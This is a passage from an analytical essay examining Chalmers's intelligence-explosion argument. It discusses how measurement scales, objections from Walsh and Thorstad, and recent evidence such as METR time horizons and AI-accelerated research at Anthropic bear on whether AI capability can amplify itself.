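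A parameter gives every possible system a finite number. If G is self-amplifying on even one parameter, and nothing stops the series, then G will pass all of these numbers, and the machines will overtake every possible system in that capacity. This conclusion is only about order, so it remains true on any other scale. The first premise fails on a logarithmic scale, but this does not refute Chalmers's argument, because the proof needs only one scale on which the premise is true.

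This also limits what rescaling can achieve. It worked in the table's example only because no possible system scored 2 or more. Suppose instead that some possible system scores 3 on Walsh's scale. His series stays below 2, so it never overtakes this system. No rescaling could then make the first premise true, because the series would have to rise without limit and still stay below that system's number.

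But a series that overtakes every possible system might not be an intelligence explosion. If all possible systems were only slightly better than humans, even the best would not be far beyond us. To rule this out, Chalmers still needs to say what counts as "far".

He also cannot rely on an endless series of generations, since he accepts that the laws of physics probably limit growth. His argument therefore needs a finite number of generations to be enough, which makes it depend on the scale again. After 49 generations, we can conclude only that G has risen a hundredfold on some scale, not that the machines have overtaken everything.

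### What H has to show

A hundredfold rise in G matters only if it lets machines do something important, so the argument depends heavily on H. The easiest way to avoid a scale is to state H as a task, such as designing a working vaccine for a new virus within a week. A machine in the series either can do this or cannot, whatever numbers we use for its G.

Chalmers instead treats H as something that rises by degrees, and he describes loose tracking in two ways that are not equivalent. He explains informally that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. But he defines loose tracking to require that, for any level of H, a high enough G must take H above that level.

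Suppose H = 2 − 1/G. As G rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, H rises from 1 to 1.9, 1.99 and 1.999. This fits the informal explanation, because every increase in G produces some increase in H. But it does not fit the definition, because H never reaches 2. If the informal explanation were enough, G could explode without H, the capacity that people care about, ever doubling.

The definition seems to exclude this case, but another of Chalmers's definitions includes it. He says that G tracks a capacity if it tracks some parameter that measures that capacity. If no possible system has an H of 2 or more, 1/(2 − H) puts systems in the same order as H and so measures the same capacity. G equals 1/(2 − H), so it loosely tracks that capacity. The second premise is then true, and Chalmers can conclude that H will rise without limit on the new scale, even though it never doubles on the old one.

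*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a realistic version of this problem. Engineers often measure how long a system runs, on average, before making a mistake. This time could go to infinity while the percentage of correct answers only reached 100. The paper compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. For decades, physicists could not tell whether the infinity in their equations at the edge of a black hole was of this kind.

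Whether such an improvement matters depends on what the system is used for. If an autopilot goes from 99 percent to 99.99 percent reliability on a dangerous manoeuvre, it fails a hundredth as often and may save many lives. The same change in a program that recommends films would make little difference. The percentages and failure rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from either scale which improvement is important.

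A defender of the restated argument therefore has to say which level of H matters and why, then show that machines can reach the necessary G before G stops growing. Chalmers doesn't estimate this for any particular capacity. His example, in which a thousandfold rise in G produces a hundredfold rise in H, only illustrates how to count the generations.

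## Whether a self-amplifying capacity can be found and measured

Chalmers suggests programming ability for G, the capacity that has to amplify itself. This is a natural choice because AI systems are programs, so building a better one is partly a programming task. The restated argument works only if we can compare programming ability across systems, if more of it brings proportionately more ability to build systems that program better, and if other abilities that people care about rise with it.

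### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one does it. This "meta-intelligence" argument is, in his view, one of the strongest against a singularity. A system that learns to recognise speech does not also learn how to improve its own learning algorithm. Walsh thinks people are similar, since we find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

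Walsh directs this argument at Chalmers's claim that if machine learning produces AI, "we" will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. But that claim supports the extension premise, and the "we" are humans. Walsh's argument has more force against the amplification premise, where the machine has to be the designer. Even there, its force depends on the skill. Being good at recognising speech doesn't help a machine design speech recognisers, but being good at programming could help it write better learning algorithms. Walsh gives a good reason to demand evidence of self-amplification for each capacity, but no reason to think that none has it.

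Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligence by definition exceeds humans in every domain, including AI research, and so could improve its successors up to whatever limits exist. He concedes that nobody knows whether such improvement is possible, so he calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's.

Yampolskiy's reply also doesn't help Chalmers because it assumes a machine that already beats people at everything, and Chalmers needs the amplification premise to explain how we get from AI+ to such a machine. A machine that is merely better than people at AI research might not satisfy strict tracking, which requires its lead in research to be at least proportionate to its lead in G.

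Walsh supported his argument with the state of machine learning in 2016. He wrote that learning algorithms had not improved especially quickly or easily, that recent gains came largely from more data and larger networks, and that any improvements to the algorithms had required human intelligence. The claim about slow progress has not held up well. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year, although their estimates for different families of models range from no reduction to fiftyfold. The claim about human intelligence is also out of date. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development.

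### Why growth might slow

Chalmers thinks that a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next increase much larger than 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Turing with an average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the gap between them was small. He also objects that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it concerns the wrong quantity, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. The last objection is especially damaging to the restated argument, in which the ability that grows has to be the ability to design.

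Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept, so his case does not depend on the measurement objection. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because the industry put in far more labour and capital as its research became 18 times less productive. Even a slight decline in productivity would add up: if improving each generation of AI took 5 percent more work than the last, the 49th improvement would take about ten times as much work as the first.

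Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Energy, capital and the laws of physics also impose limits.

Many of these objections are about the speed of progress, but G′ depends only on how good a successor a system can build, however long that takes. Slow research therefore threatens Chalmers's claim that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades, but strict tracking can still hold. Physical limits are more serious because they can lower G′. Problems that a designer could never solve can lower it too.

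Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains need not lead to a limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, although each step is smaller than the last. But this doesn't help an argument that needs a limited number of generations, because the sum takes more than 10⁴³ steps to reach 100.

Designers who make only small changes might also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, like a climber on a low hill who would have to go down before going higher. Chalmers answers that the space of possible designs has an enormous number of dimensions, and therefore many paths. He adds that designers can use "hill-leaping", seeing a promising area some distance away and going straight to it.

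Something like a leap occurred in AI in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to these models. But people made this leap, and it does not guarantee that another will be available when machines need one.

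### What "twice as capable" means on current scales

Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores. The unit's size is as arbitrary as the zero, because we can change it and adjust α to match.

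Because this is an interval scale, it can show that one improvement is twice as large as another, but not that one model is twice as capable as another. The best models gained about 0.55 units per year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The evaluation group METR measures programming more directly. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time has a true zero, so this is a ratio scale, and a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months among recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to produce a measure with consistent exponential growth, and this one tracks programming, Chalmers's own candidate for G.

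The exponential growth still depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict a model's horizon fairly well from its capability score, C, using the formula horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58). Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so the same progress is linear in C and exponential in the horizon. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4, which by this formula gives it a horizon about 48 times as long.

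The horizon's units are easier to understand, but a horizon 48 times as long need not mean 48 times as much programming ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

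The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Designing AI is closer to the companies' internal work than to a benchmark, so the shorter horizons are probably more relevant to Chalmers's argument. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

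A third measure, pretraining loss, comes from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures how well the model can compress the information in text. Loss has a natural zero, perfect prediction, so halving it has a clear meaning. But researchers often express the same result as perplexity, the exponential of loss, and halving the loss does not halve the perplexity.

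Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, shows the effect by comparing loss, where lower is better, with the AECI. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built from Ho and colleagues' method.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
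|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four on loss but only third on the AECI. Rescaling either measure can't remove this disagreement, because rescaling never changes the order. Loss and the AECI measure different capacities, and anyone who wants to use one of them as G has to explain why that one helps a system build better systems.

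### How far AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on amplification comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

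This estimate rests mainly on the finding that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An interval scale is enough for this comparison, just as degrees Celsius are enough to show that one room is warming twice as fast as another. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. That counts against Thorstad's expectation of a slowdown, but only in the short term.

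Outsiders cannot fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's own public estimate was slightly lower. Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

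In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers the rival explanation that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The writer notes that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, then continued at a steady rate.

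A new training method should produce one jump in the rate of progress, while a feedback loop should keep raising the rate as models improve. We would need a longer record to tell the two explanations apart, and false alarms are common. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress that never accelerated, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time.

Controlled trials would give clearer evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In a progress report from February, METR (2026) found signs that newer models speed up software developers, unlike the models of early 2025. METR forbade AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and developers had started to withhold the tasks they least wanted to do without it.

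Faster programming may also contribute less to research than it seems to. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled coding and other research work as activities that may or may not substitute for each other. If they cannot, a team that used to spend half its time on coding could at most double its output, even if coding became instantaneous, because the other work would take as long as before. Programming ability would then be too narrow to serve as G, and Chalmers would need a broader capacity that included choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

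Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, this is not yet strict tracking. People and models at Anthropic work together, so the results do not show what a model could build alone. The results also concern speed, which does not affect G′.

Suppose we ignore these differences and use the pace of research as a rough substitute for G′. If the time horizon rises tenfold in a year while the pace doubles, G has grown much more than G′, and strict tracking fails. On the AECI, the same models might go from 150 to 165. G then rises by only 10 percent while G′ doubles, so strict tracking appears to hold easily. The AECI calculation is invalid because ratios on an interval scale have no meaning. But the time horizon isn't a clear ratio measure of programming ability either, as Fithian's results show.

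Anthropic proposes measuring, among other things, the share of AI research that AI performs. This bears more directly on whether machines can design machines, but the share would stop rising at 100 percent, even if each generation of AI was still better at research than the last.

A more direct test would be to give two generations of models the same computing power and time, and have each train a successor without human help. If the model that was better at programming reliably trained the successor that was better at programming, we would know that G and G′ rise together, whatever scale we used. We would still need a ratio scale to know whether they rise in proportion.

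### Whether other abilities rise too

An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues describe an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to the capability scale that Ho and colleagues had built. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

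Claudiness is an exception that should worry a defender of the argument. If developers concentrate on programming to help build the next model, the abilities that people care about could fall behind. Chalmers's partial answer is that G only needs to track the ability to create systems with H. A model that is poor at vision might still write excellent software for training a model that is good at it. Benchmark scores do not test this, because they measure a model's own abilities rather than those of the systems it could build.

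Loose tracking allows H to rise more slowly than G, but if H rises much more slowly, many more generations may be needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of G raised H by only 20 percent. G would then have to increase about 40-million-fold for H to increase a hundredfold. If G grew by 10 percent per generation, that would take 184 generations, compared with 49 if H rose in proportion to G. 184 is nearly twice the 100 generations that Chalmers mentions when he limits how long the proportionality thesis has to hold.
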